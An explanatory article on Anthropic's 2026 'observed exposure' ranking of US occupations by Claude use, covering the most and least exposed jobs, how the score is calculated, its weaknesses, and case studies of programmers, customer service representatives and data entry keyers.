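# The occupations most and least exposed to AI in Anthropic's March 2026 observed exposure ranking

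## The ranking and the terms needed to read it

Observed exposure is a score from 0 to 100% that estimates how much of a US occupation's work consists of tasks people already do with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced it in *Labor market impacts of AI* on 5 March 2026 and calculated it for about 800 occupations. Computer programmers came first, at 74.5%. Cooks, lifeguards and many other hands-on occupations, which together employ 30% of US workers, scored zero.

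Anthropic charted these ten occupations as the most exposed:

| Rank | Occupation | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer programmers | 74.5% |
| 2 | Customer service representatives | 70.1% |
| 3 | Data entry keyers | 67.1% |
| 4 | Medical records specialists | 66.7% |
| 5 | Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% |
| 6 | Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing, except technical and scientific products | 62.8% |
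| 7 | Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% |
| 8 | Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 51.9% |
| 9 | Information security analysts | 48.6% |
| 10 | Computer user support specialists | 46.8% |

*Jobs Most (and Least) Likely to be Affected by AI*, an article by the journalist Osborn, gives the figures to one decimal place. CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* lists the same ten occupations in the same order, with rounded figures. Press lists shorten the sixth job title to "sales reps", but it covers people who sell goods for wholesalers and manufacturers, mostly to other businesses, and excludes shop assistants.

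*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) includes a table of high-scoring occupations drawn from the same study. The table matches Anthropic's chart on eight occupations but also includes medical transcriptionists (63.6%) and database architects (57.9%), which the chart omits. By score, those two would rank sixth and eighth, leaving the first five places unchanged but pushing information security analysts and computer user support specialists off the list. The main text of the study gives no reason for the omission. It may be due to a gap in the employment figures for those jobs, but that is a guess.

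*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a mean score of 8.0% across occupations, so even the tenth most exposed occupation scores nearly six times the average.

Many occupations score zero, the bottom of the ranking. Massenkoff and McCrory name six as examples: cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants. Some press lists of "safe" jobs include occupations that the study's text doesn't name. Osborn's list, for example, includes plumbers, electricians, carpenters and nursing assistants.

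A zero means that an occupation's tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's traffic to pass a minimum count. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the later paper *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) points out, people may do a task without AI, with a rival product, or too seldom for the sample to catch. The paper also found that only 7.6% of the tasks it could match to the Claude data score above zero, so a zero is normal for tasks of every kind. The score also excludes robots, which Anthropic covers in a separate index, *What work can robots do?* (2026). That index rates robots as able to perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings.

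### Who made the score, and from what

Massenkoff and McCrory are economists at Anthropic, which sells the product whose use they measured. They have records that outside economists lack, but their employer has a stake in the result, since a high score is partly evidence that customers find Claude useful. They have posted the scores for every task and occupation, and outside researchers have used them. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, rebuilt a version of the measure to test it. But the download doesn't include the conversations, so readers can't check how Anthropic sorted them into tasks.

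The usage data date from August and November 2025 and come from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's recurring study of what people do with Claude. In the index's June edition, Anthropic (2026) writes that earlier editions used seven-day samples, so the ranking is based on a few weeks of traffic at most. Anthropic also reports that use of Claude has shifted since mid-2025 from conversations towards long-running jobs done with less supervision, so the ranking best describes late 2025.

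The ranking also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut calculate that tasks from computer and mathematical occupations make up 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app, while those occupations account for 3.4% of US employment. Economists call this distortion platform selection. The users of one AI product are not a representative sample of workers, so a score built from their activity partly reflects who they are.

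Anthropic has corrected the paper once. On 8 March, it fixed reversed labels on a chart of hiring rates, according to the technology news site TechInformed. The correction did not involve the ranking.

### Tasks, occupations and ways of using an AI

Claude is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce text in reply to text. Here, "text" includes prose, computer code, tables and filled-in forms. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are also language models.

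To connect such a program to jobs, economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assess each task separately. Yin and Ogut trace this approach to Autor, Levy and Murnane's 2003 work on computerisation. Massenkoff and McCrory use teaching as an example. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so a teacher is less exposed than someone who can do their whole job remotely.

The list of tasks comes from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Version 30.2 links 923 detailed occupations to their tasks in 18,796 pairings. Each task is a short statement, such as "Slice fruits, vegetables, desserts, or meats for use in food service" for baristas. One of the tasks for political scientists is to draft legislative proposals, speeches and policy papers. The ranking has about 800 occupations rather than 923, most likely because researchers usually merge specialties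 that share a government job code. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions that uses the same scores, merges 911 detailed occupations into 786 this way.

Anthropic matches the content of a conversation to an O*NET task and credits the occupation that typically performs that task, because it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people who use Claude. If a shop owner has Claude write a small program to track her stock, the request counts towards a programming task, although she is not a programmer. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's April 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks account for only 4% of Claude sessions, which is consistent with managers using Claude for other kinds of work. The programmers' 74.5% therefore describes programming work more than it describes people with that job title.

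Requests reach Claude in two main ways. A person can type into Anthropic's own app, or another company's software can send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. For example, a retailer's website might use the API to pass a customer's complaint to Claude and then post the reply, possibly without any employee seeing the exchange. Massenkoff and McCrory mention API traffic when they explain why customer service representatives rank second.

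The study also separates automated use, in which someone hands Claude a whole task, from augmentative use, in which a person works through the task with Claude's help. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the contrast as fully delegating a task versus "batting the ball back and forth", and conceded that the line was subtle. A programmer who asks for a finished function and pastes it in is automating, while one who spends an hour with Claude hunting for a bug is augmenting. Anthropic's January 2026 index report put augmentative use at just over half of conversations in the Claude app, while automated use dominated API traffic. Observed exposure gives augmentative use half weight because Massenkoff and McCrory think automated use better predicts effects on jobs.

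A score is roughly the share of an occupation's working time that goes to tasks for which people measurably use Claude, with tasks counting for less where people use it as a helper. A task counts as covered once it appears often enough in work-related traffic, whether Claude handles most instances of it across the country or a tiny fraction. The programmers' score of about three-quarters therefore doesn't mean that they have handed that much of their work to Claude.

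### From capability to job loss

Observed exposure covers only whether AI could do a task and whether people use it for that task, not whether the job changes or disappears as a result. Discussions of AI and work often fail to separate these four questions.

What a language model can do and what people use it for often differ. The study's capability ratings come from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged in 2023 whether a language model could halve the time each task takes. They gave the top rating to authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory think the rating is right, but they have not observed Claude doing this work. Legal constraints, specialised software and the need for a human check can all limit use. The gap can also be large across a whole field. In *How AI will reshape work*, Yanatma puts architecture and engineering at 84.8%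 for capability and roughly 4% for observed exposure.

Press coverage of the ranking has blurred the difference. CBS News defined exposure as the percentage of a job's tasks that AI could potentially speed up or help with, which describes capability. Osborn reported that 97% of the tasks analysed are now feasible for AI, but the study found that 97% of the tasks already appearing in Claude's traffic fall into categories that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. The figure shows that people mostly use Claude for things it was expected to be able to do. It doesn't measure how many of the economy's tasks are feasible.

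An occupation's score is not enough to tell whether AI use will change the job. Suppose Claude drafts most of a market researcher's reports. She might write more reports, spend the time with clients, or find that her employer needs fewer researchers, and her occupation's score would be the same in each case. Economists disagree about what to expect. Massenkoff and McCrory cite Gans and Goldfarb (2025), who consider jobs in which the work is worthless unless every task goes well. In such jobs, employment might change only once AI has reached all the tasks. They also cite Hampole and colleagues (2025), who argue that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks can counteract the reduction. Observed exposure is an average, so two occupations with the same score can differ widely in how concentrated their exposure is.

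The ranking is even weaker evidence of job loss, although the study's summary introduces observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk". Yin and Ogut argue that usage records capture help given to active users more directly than they capture the replacement of workers, partly because people who have lost their work to AI may no longer appear in the records. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves caution that a prominent earlier study judged roughly a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, yet a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth. They also found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

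Official employment forecasts also differ within the top ten. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment between 2024 and 2034 to fall by 6% for computer programmers and grow by 7% for medical records specialists, although the two occupations' observed exposure differs by less than eight points.

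## How the score is calculated from capability ratings and Claude use

A task adds to an occupation's observed exposure only if it appears at least 100 times in the work-related traffic Anthropic examined and has a theoretical capability score, β, of at least 0.5. A task that meets both conditions receives a task coverage between 0.5 and 1, which rises with the automated share of its use. The occupation's score is the average coverage of all its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

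Massenkoff and McCrory describe these steps in words and put the mathematics in a separate appendix. Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, and Jennifer Steele and Isabella Cruz give the same thresholds in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, which compares seven measures of exposure.

### How Eloundou and colleagues rated capability in 2023

β predates the usage data by two years. To produce it, Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, go through 19,265 tasks from O*NET. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve its time without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 if neither would do.

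The raters had to assume a fairly weak model. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, the model "alone" could take in no more than 2,000 words and knew nothing of recent events. Searching for information or handling images counted as extra software. Claude no longer had those limits by late 2025, and Massenkoff and McCrory list updating the ratings as a future improvement. Mouchel and colleagues add that GPT-4 produced the widely used version of the ratings. It judged tasks from their descriptions, without evidence about the workplace and without having to explain its reasoning.

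The value of 0.5 is a convention that no observation could confirm. It gives half credit for a speed-up that depends on software somebody may still have to build. The choice matters a great deal when researchers use β by itself. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 13.5% of tasks and the middle rating to 41.4%, so most of the work that β treats as feasible is in the middle group. Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations whose average β exceeds 0.5 and found 5.5 million with no credit for the middle group, 36.2 million with the usual half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

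Observed exposure uses β only to decide whether a task can count. Tasks rated 0.5 and 1 both qualify, and β has no further effect on their coverage. A task with the middle rating of 0.5 can therefore count as much as one rated 1, provided that people actually use Claude for it.

The cutoff at a β of 0.5 excludes many tasks but little Claude use. Steele and Cruz put the share of tasks below it at about 44%. In the four Economic Index reports that preceded the study, those tasks accounted for only 3% of Claude use, and tasks at or above the cutoff made up the 97% that the study cites. Tasks with a β of 1, about one in seven, accounted for 68% of use, and the middle group accounted for the other 29%.

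This doesn't prove that the individual ratings are accurate. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that pass the gate and checked how well β separates those with measurable Claude use from those without. In a random pair with one task of each kind, β is higher for the used task about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), which is barely better than chance. The two findings are compatible because a few very popular tasks with a β of 1 can dominate total use even if β is a poor guide to the rest. Anthropic reports that in November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use in the Claude app and 32% of API traffic.

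A task rated 0 gets zero coverage however heavily people use Claude for it, so the ranking can never show that the rating was too low. Mouchel and colleagues raise this as a problem for anyone who uses Anthropic's scores to test the 2023 ratings, because the scores are calculated partly from those ratings.

A β that is too high does not distort the score in the same way, because a task with no observed use has zero coverage whatever its β. The drug-refill task, for example, has a β of 1 but no observed use. That rating may be too high. Mouchel and colleagues wrote stricter rating instructions in 2026, which give software that checks prescriptions against databases and regulations as an example of a tool that a language model would still need. Under those instructions the task might get a β of 0.5, but its coverage would still be zero.

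### From Claude's traffic to task coverage

Anthropic counts both work-related conversations in the Claude app and requests through the API. Mouchel and colleagues say the minimum of 100 observations is about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies a total of about four million. That is consistent with the size of Anthropic's public data for August 2025 alone. Those data contain 1,909,132 queries from a single week, split almost evenly between the app and the API.

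Steele and Cruz, who used the August data to build their own measure, describe the queries as global. If the ranking uses the same counts, as the totals suggest, then the 100 observations needed for a task to count for a US occupation could have come from anywhere. Steele and Cruz also note that the August release doesn't separate work from personal use. Anthropic must have used information outside the release to separate them for the ranking.

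The minimum of 100 observations protects users' privacy and excludes tasks with too little data. It is the same for every task, regardless of how many people perform it or how often. This favours common tasks, which have far more chances to reach the minimum.

O*NET often lists nearly the same activity under several occupations, so Massenkoff and McCrory split the observations between tasks that are very close in meaning. If 160 conversations fit two such tasks equally well, each task would get 80. If the split comes before the threshold is applied, both tasks would fail, even though the activity as a whole would have passed.

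Most tasks fail at least one of the two tests, so only 7.6% of those that Mouchel and colleagues matched score above zero. In a smaller set of 3,391 tasks from the same researchers, the usage test excluded more tasks than the capability test. A language model could supposedly speed up the 1,863 tasks with a β of at least 0.5, but only 257 of those had enough use to score, leaving roughly six in seven at zero.

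Many of these tasks are far from the threshold. In the August data, Steele and Cruz found no queries for 15,229 of 17,659 tasks. The 643 most popular tasks averaged 1,829 queries each, but the next 828 averaged only 103. The ranking pools two periods and leaves out personal use, so its counts will differ from these. Still, hundreds of tasks are probably close enough to 100 for an ordinary change in traffic to move them across the threshold.

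For a task that passes, the next step depends on how people use Claude for it. Claude itself sorts the conversations into five patterns. Three count as augmentative: asking Claude to check or edit something, asking it to explain something, and refining a piece of work with it over several turns. The two automated patterns are giving Claude a task outright and giving it a task that it carries out with only small corrections along the way. Task coverage follows from the automated share:

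task coverage = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

With purely augmentative use, a task gets 0.5. With purely automated use, it gets 1.

API traffic enters this share in a way that the study's main text doesn't spell out. Mouchel and colleagues give the calculation in their appendix:

automated share = (automated app conversations + all API requests) ÷ (all work-related app conversations + all API requests)

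Every API request counts as automated, whatever it contains. The stated reason is that companies that connect Claude to their own software have built it more deeply into their work. That is a fair generalisation, but in its September 2025 index report, Anthropic found automated patterns in 77% of business use through the API, not all of it. Steele and Cruz put the API figure at about 70%, partly because they count unclassified queries as augmentative.

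The resulting error is small for an average task. A task for which people use Claude only through the API gets a coverage of 1, but would get 0.885 if 77% of that use were actually automated. The error could reach 0.5 for a task whose API requests are all augmentative, if any such task exists. The rule raises scores most for occupations with a lot of API traffic, which include customer service representatives, according to Massenkoff and McCrory.

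In the figures from Mouchel and colleagues, mean coverage is 0.067 across all matched tasks, including those that score zero. Since 7.6% of the tasks score above zero, those tasks must average about 0.88, which corresponds to an automated share of roughly three-quarters. Descriptions of the method emphasize the half weight for augmentative use, but it lowers the score of most covered tasks only slightly.

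### Who decided how long each task takes

The last step combines the tasks into an occupation:

observed exposure = the sum, over all the occupation's tasks, of (share of working time × task coverage)

Tasks with zero coverage stay in the calculation, so the score is a percentage of all working time. Massenkoff and McCrory introduce the measure as a question about the tasks "that LLMs could theoretically speed up", which might be misread to mean that the score is a percentage of those tasks alone.

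No official source reports how long US workers spend on each O*NET task. O*NET asks workers how important a task is and how often they do it, but neither answer shows how long it takes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of barbers, who rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, though they surely spend much longer cutting hair. Frequency doesn't measure time either, because one phone call and one data analysis would each count as a single instance.

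Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate the times. McCrory and a colleague, Alex Tamkin, had done the same in a 2025 productivity study. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Tamkin and McCrory gave a language model a short description of each task and asked how much time workers in the occupation spend on it. They checked that differently worded prompts gave consistent answers, but they didn't compare the answers with any outside record of working time. The ranking probably relies on the same estimates or very similar ones. In their earlier paper, Mouchel and colleagues object that weights obtained this way add "another layer of opaque model judgment" to the measure. These weights are at least the third such layer, after GPT-4's ratings and Claude's sorting of conversations into patterns.

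Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the frequency of each task from O*NET's surveys and asked a language model only which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They then calculated durations that are consistent with those comparisons and add up to a typical working day. This still depends on a model's judgment, but a model is more likely to be right about which task takes longer than about what percentage of the week a task takes. As a check, they also collected data from workers in several occupations.

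Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the weights can matter. Massage therapists look highly exposed on a β-type measure that ignores how long tasks take, since 44% of their weighted tasks are feasible for a language model. But by the researchers' estimate, these tasks, such as keeping treatment records and drawing up treatment plans, fill only 16% of working hours. Weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed jobs on that measure, and the changes tended to remove clerical jobs and add analytical ones.

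Those 11 changes don't apply directly to Anthropic's ranking, which already weights tasks by time, but they suggest that an error in the time estimates could reorder the top of the list. Steele and Cruz, however, write that Massenkoff and McCrory found their occupation scores insensitive to the time weights. Both findings may be right, because a list of about 800 occupations can keep its general order while many jobs near the top change places.

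### The calculation for an invented job

The following job and its figures are invented. A grants officer at a charity has four tasks: she drafts applications (A), checks spending against the charity's accounting system (B), prepares filings for a small regulator (C) and visits the projects the charity funds (D).

| Task | Share of time | β | Work-related observations | Automated share | Task coverage | Adds to score |
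|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drafting applications | 40% | 1 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.9 | 36 points |
| B. Checking spending | 30% | 0.5 | 400 | 20% | 0.6 | 18 points |
| C. Filings for the regulator | 20% | 1 | 60 | not needed | 0 | 0 points |
| D. Visiting projects | 10% | 0 | 2,000 | not needed | 0 | 0 points |

Her occupation's observed exposure is 54%. If the score used only β, with the same time weights, it would be 75%, made up of 40 points for A, 15 for B, 20 for C and none for D.

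Task A's automated share might come from 500 app conversations, 300 of them automated, and 500 API requests, which all count as automated. That makes 800 out of 1,000. If only 77% of the API requests were really automated, the task's coverage would be 0.84 and the occupation's score would fall to about 52%.

Task C fails for lack of use, like the drug refills. Task D fails because GPT-4 would have rated visiting a project as something a language model can't do, so the 2,000 conversations in which people planned visits or wrote them up don't add to the score.

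Suppose that traffic for task C grows from 60 observations to just over 100, all of them augmentative. Its coverage rises from 0 to 0.5, and the occupation's score rises from 54% to 64%. The entire ten-point increase occurs when the task crosses the threshold, and further augmentative use adds nothing. An occupation's score could therefore rise between two editions of the ranking because of a small increase in use near the threshold, while a much larger increase in use of a task that already counts might not change the score.

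In the same example, the covered tasks, A and B, fill 70% of the working time. Counting only the automated part of their use would give 38% (32 points from A and 6 from B). Observed exposure is 54%, halfway between the two. The score is at this midpoint for every occupation because the formula gives each covered task half its weight for being covered and the other half in proportion to its automated use.

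### What 74.5% means for programmers

Computer programmers score 74.5%. Because a task's coverage never exceeds 1, their covered tasks must fill at least 74.5% of their working time, and could fill all of it. If those tasks had the average coverage of about 0.88, they would fill about 85%. The range is wider for computer user support specialists, who rank tenth with a score of 46.8%. Their covered tasks could fill between 46.8% and 93.6% of their time.

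These percentages don't measure the share of work that AI does, because the formula leaves out how often people do a task without Claude, how much of the task Claude completes, and whether the result is good.

Like CBS News, other outlets presented the score as a measure of what AI can do. Allwork.Space ran a Fortune graphic with a caption that called the figures "the share of job tasks that AI can perform now". AI Productivity, a small website, opened its report by claiming that "75% of what computer programmers do can now be handled by AI", though it later distinguished capability from actual use.

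A task with purely augmentative use scores 0.5 because Massenkoff and McCrory chose to give such use half weight, not because they measured Claude doing half of the task. Their figure of "75% coverage" for programmers therefore doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of the job, though a reader who hasn't seen the formula will naturally take it that way. Even specialists such as Steele and Cruz make this mistake, writing that a task's score can be read as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025.

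An occupation's observed exposure can exceed its β, because the two scales treat the middle group of tasks differently. A task with a β of 0.5 adds only half its time to the β average, but with fully automated use it adds all of its time to observed exposure. If people fully automated tasks A, B and C, the grants officer's occupation would reach 90% on observed exposure, compared with 75% on β. This is easy to miss in Anthropic's chart, which shows β as the area that language models could cover and observed exposure as the part they have covered so far. Anthropic expects the second area to grow until it fills the first.

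Market research analysts and marketing specialists, fifth in the ranking, appear to score higher on observed exposure than on β, the capability rating. Their observed exposure is 64.8%, while Mouchel and colleagues put market research analysts at about 0.50 on β. The comparison is rough because Mouchel and colleagues took their time weights from O*NET's surveys rather than Claude's estimates, which may explain some of the gap. The gap doesn't mean that these analysts use AI for more than it can do, and subtracting one score from the other isn't a safe way to measure unused potential.

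The case also bears on a disagreement over whether the formula multiplies by the capability rating or uses it as a gate. Yin and Ogut multiplied when they rebuilt the measure, so a task rated 0.5 counts half as much as a task rated 1. Multiplying would lower the grants officer's occupation from 54% to 45%, and no occupation could score higher than its β if the time weights were the same. The market research figures therefore fit the gate better, and Steele and Cruz also describe a gate.

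Steele and Cruz give the highest observed exposure of any occupation as 0.73, but programmers score 74.5% in Anthropic's ranking, and the difference is unexplained. It is too large to be rounding. If programmers had dropped out when Steele and Cruz matched their datasets, the highest remaining score would be the 70.1% of customer service representatives. Perhaps Steele and Cruz recalculated the scores from the task data with slightly different weights, since they use 872 detailed occupations and Anthropic's file uses broader job codes. The difference of 1.5 points is smaller than programmers' lead of more than four points over second place.

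### How much the ranking depends on these choices

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that many of the steps rest on judgment. In an endnote they ask whether β should enter as 0, 0.5 and 1 or in some other form, how much use is "significant", how much more automated use should count than augmentative use, and how to treat a rare task that closely resembles a popular one. They recalculated the scores with many combinations of answers and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the occupations in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. They report that the correlation was "exceedingly high" throughout.

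The check is useful because the employment analysis compares the top quartile of workers with the zero-exposure group. That comparison depends on which jobs are near the top and which are at the bottom, not on whether a job scores 54% or 64%. The check makes it unlikely that a choice such as the half weight for augmentative use determines which group a job falls into.

The correlation doesn't support the percentages, because a Spearman correlation compares only ranks. If every score were halved, the correlation between the old and new scores would be exactly 1. The grants officer's occupation would score 38% if augmentative use counted for nothing and 70% if it counted in full, but it might hold the same rank in both cases. The programmers' score of 74.5% therefore depends on the weights, even if their first place doesn't.

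A high correlation across the whole list can also hide substantial changes in rank within a small part of it. Occupations made up of physical tasks will score at or near zero under almost any version of the formula, and desk jobs with popular tasks will score well above them. This division does much to keep the correlation high, so a high correlation is little evidence of whether, for instance, financial analysts belong above or below software testers.

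Steele and Cruz report that Massenkoff and McCrory found the scores somewhat sensitive to how broadly tasks are grouped. Steele and Cruz saw the same when they experimented with Anthropic's data. O*NET sorts its thousands of tasks into 41 broad activities, such as "thinking creatively" or "getting information". If researchers measure AI use at that level, an occupation is credited with use across the whole category, including tasks that its own workers never do. The ranking avoids this by using narrow tasks, but many of those tasks then have too few observations to count.

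Every version in the check also draws on the same records. Changing the threshold or the weights can't add tasks that people do with ChatGPT or specialised software, and it can't correct for the platform selection that Yin and Ogut describe. If programmers are heavily over-represented among Claude's users, the versions will agree because programming tasks will easily pass the threshold in all of them.

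## Usage evidence: what puts the five highest-scoring occupations at the top

Anthropic's chart of the ten most exposed occupations shows the task that people most often automate with Claude in each job, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The table below lists that task for the top five, as paraphrased in Harici's *Anthropic study finds AI adoption remains well below its technical potential*. The table also includes estimates of how much of the working day each job's covered tasks fill.

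| Occupation | Observed exposure | Task named in the chart | Estimated time in covered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | Writing, updating and maintaining programs | 84% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | Dealing with customers and their complaints | 79% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | Reading source documents and entering the data | 76% |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | Compiling, summarising and coding patient data | 75% |
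| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% | Reporting findings in charts and plain text | 73% |

The estimates divide each score by 88.7%, the average coverage of all tasks that score above zero. That average comes from *Which work tasks does AI penetrate*, an anonymous tabulation of the task scores Anthropic released. The figure for any one job can differ from this average.

The scoring rule gives no scores between zero and 0.5, so the scores don't support the tabulation's conclusion that AI either dominates a type of task or doesn't touch it. Some of the 204 tasks with 100% coverage may have barely a hundred observations, all of them API requests.

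### Computer programmers

In the US classification, computer programmers write, change and test code, usually from specifications drawn up by software developers, web developers or other people, according to O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*. Software developers are a separate occupation that includes most people with the job title "software engineer". They work out what users need and design the software, and many also write much of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 120,000 programmers in the US and about 1.7 million software developers, so the top-ranked occupation is small.

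O*NET OnLine lists writing, analysing, reviewing and rewriting programs as programmers' top-rated task, followed by correcting errors. VaView's *Computer Programmers*, a career-information page, adds conducting trial runs, writing documentation, maintaining software for specific jobs such as tracking inventory, and consulting managers and engineers about what a program is meant to do. Apart from the consulting, nearly all of this work is producing or changing text on a screen.

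Heavy use of one task isn't enough to put a job at the top. The most common task in Claude's traffic is modifying software to correct errors, which Anthropic put at 6% of app conversations and a tenth of API records in November 2025. In Harici's paraphrase of the chart, that is the representative task for software quality assurance analysts and testers, who rank eighth with an observed exposure of 51.9%. Once a task counts, extra traffic doesn't by itself raise its coverage, so the score depends on the rest of the job.

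The rest of a programmer's job consists mostly of similar tasks. A request for Claude to write, repair, test or add comments to a function resembles something on the programmer task list, and there are enough programming requests for each of these tasks to count.

Software developers spend part of their time on requirements, design and coordination, which generate less of this traffic. They are not in Anthropic's chart or the top-ten table from Mouchel and colleagues, so their score must be below 51.9%, the lowest in that table. Massenkoff and McCrory's employment-weighted average for computer and mathematical occupations also suggests a lower score, since it is only 33% and developers are by far the largest occupation in the group. The 74.5% score therefore does not apply to software engineers.

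Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 34% of Claude app conversations in November 2025, down from a peak of 40% in March, according to Anthropic. Their share of API traffic was 46%, slightly higher than in August. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that people in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of its survey respondents, which it described as comparable to those occupations' share of Claude use.

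Programmers use Claude through both chat and the API, and the API use may raise the score more than it should. Some coding tools, such as Cursor, send their users' requests to Claude through an API. A programmer who spends an hour using such a tool to work through a bug is using Claude as a helper, but if her requests reach Anthropic's own API, the scoring rule counts them all as automated.

Users are also moving towards delegation. Anthropic compared ordinary Claude sessions with sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude edits and runs code itself, and rated Claude's freedom to make decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions that produced scripts and code snippets scored 0.53 points higher in Claude Code. Across all kinds of output, the average difference was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. If programmers keep delegating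 more, their observed exposure could rise even if Claude covers no new tasks.

Consulting colleagues about a program's purpose is the most obvious candidate for an uncovered task, although people can use Claude to prepare the questions.

Controlled trials give a less dramatic picture than the score. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran in early 2025 at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Most developers used Cursor with Claude models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

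METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, and that interval also included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

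Both trials measured how fast people work with AI, not whether an employer could do without those workers. The participants were also closer to software developers than to programmers in the narrow sense. A programmer who receives a finished specification might gain more because she has less to explain to the AI, but neither trial tested this.

### Customer service representatives

The first task in College Board's *Customer Service Representatives* is talking with customers by phone or in person to give information, take orders, cancel accounts or hear complaints. Representatives also record these conversations, check that customers' problems have been fixed and contact customers with answers. VaView's *Customer Service Representatives* adds calculating charges, collecting payments, completing forms and referring unresolved complaints to other departments.

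Anthropic attributes the high score to the job's main tasks appearing increasingly in "first-party API traffic", meaning requests sent directly to Anthropic. The data exclude requests sent through cloud providers such as Amazon, which also sell access to Claude. Large companies often buy software this way, so the ranking may be missing a good deal of customer service use.

Anthropic matches exchanges to tasks by content, so a typed question about a refund can count towards a task that O*NET describes as a telephone call. The 70.1% is therefore not evidence that Claude answers telephone calls.

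Office and administrative tasks, which include customer service and data entry, rose three percentage points between August and November 2025 to 13% of API traffic. Anthropic interprets this as businesses automating routine work such as email, document processing, customer relations and scheduling. But not all occupations in the group score high. Yanatma reports that observed exposure in office and administrative jobs is 38% of their theoretical capability, which Massenkoff and McCrory put at 90%. The group's average observed exposure must therefore be about 34%, half the score of customer service representatives.

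An API request can come from a chatbot that answers the customer directly or from software that drafts a reply for an employee to edit. The score counts both as automated. It also can't separate questions that an employee would otherwise have answered from questions that the customer would never have phoned to ask. The API evidence therefore shows that companies use Claude for this kind of work, but not how many fewer calls their employees take.

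Claude also doesn't always succeed. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude judge from the transcripts whether each request had succeeded. App conversations that required less than a high school education, such as basic questions about products, succeeded 70% of the time. In API traffic, the rate was about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour. Each API record contains only one exchange, so some apparent failures may have been resolved later. A company that automates its replies still needs people for the cases that go wrong, and "refer unresolved grievances" may become a larger part of the job.

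The final version of *Generative AI at Work*, the best-known field study of customer support, appeared in 2025, but it covers an AI assistant introduced in 2020 and 2021. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a software company as it introduced the assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

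The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than assigning it at random, so the study was not a controlled trial. The assistant also helped human agents, whereas much of the API traffic behind the score may come from systems that reply on their own. The study shows that workers got faster, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a company removes the worker from the exchange, which is the case that matters most for the second-ranked job.

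### Data entry keyers and the success-weighted measure

Data entry keyers have nine tasks in O*NET. The main one is to read source documents, such as bills or sales reports, and enter their data into a system. Singulariki's *Compile data or documentation* lists another task, compiling, sorting and verifying data before entering it, which workers also rate as highly important. Others include correcting errors, keeping logs and storing the finished documents.

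In the January 2026 report, Anthropic found only two of data entry keyers' nine tasks in its app data, but one of them was reading and entering data. Counting all tasks equally would give the job a score of 22%. Its observed exposure is 67.1% because the calculation weights tasks by time, and keyers spend most of their day reading and entering data.

Data entry keyers' third place therefore depends heavily on Claude's estimate of how long one task takes. Suppose that task's true share of time were ten percentage points lower, with the difference going to uncovered tasks. If the task had full coverage, the score would fall to 57.1%, and the job would drop to seventh in Anthropic's chart. Keyers very likely still spend most of their day keying, so the general result seems safe even if the exact rank isn't.

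Massenkoff and McCrory write that the main task "sees significant automation", but they don't say whether the requests come through the app or the API. A firm with thousands of invoices would more naturally use the API, because its software can send each document and store the answer without anyone copying text into a chat window. The January figures show that the task also appears in the app.

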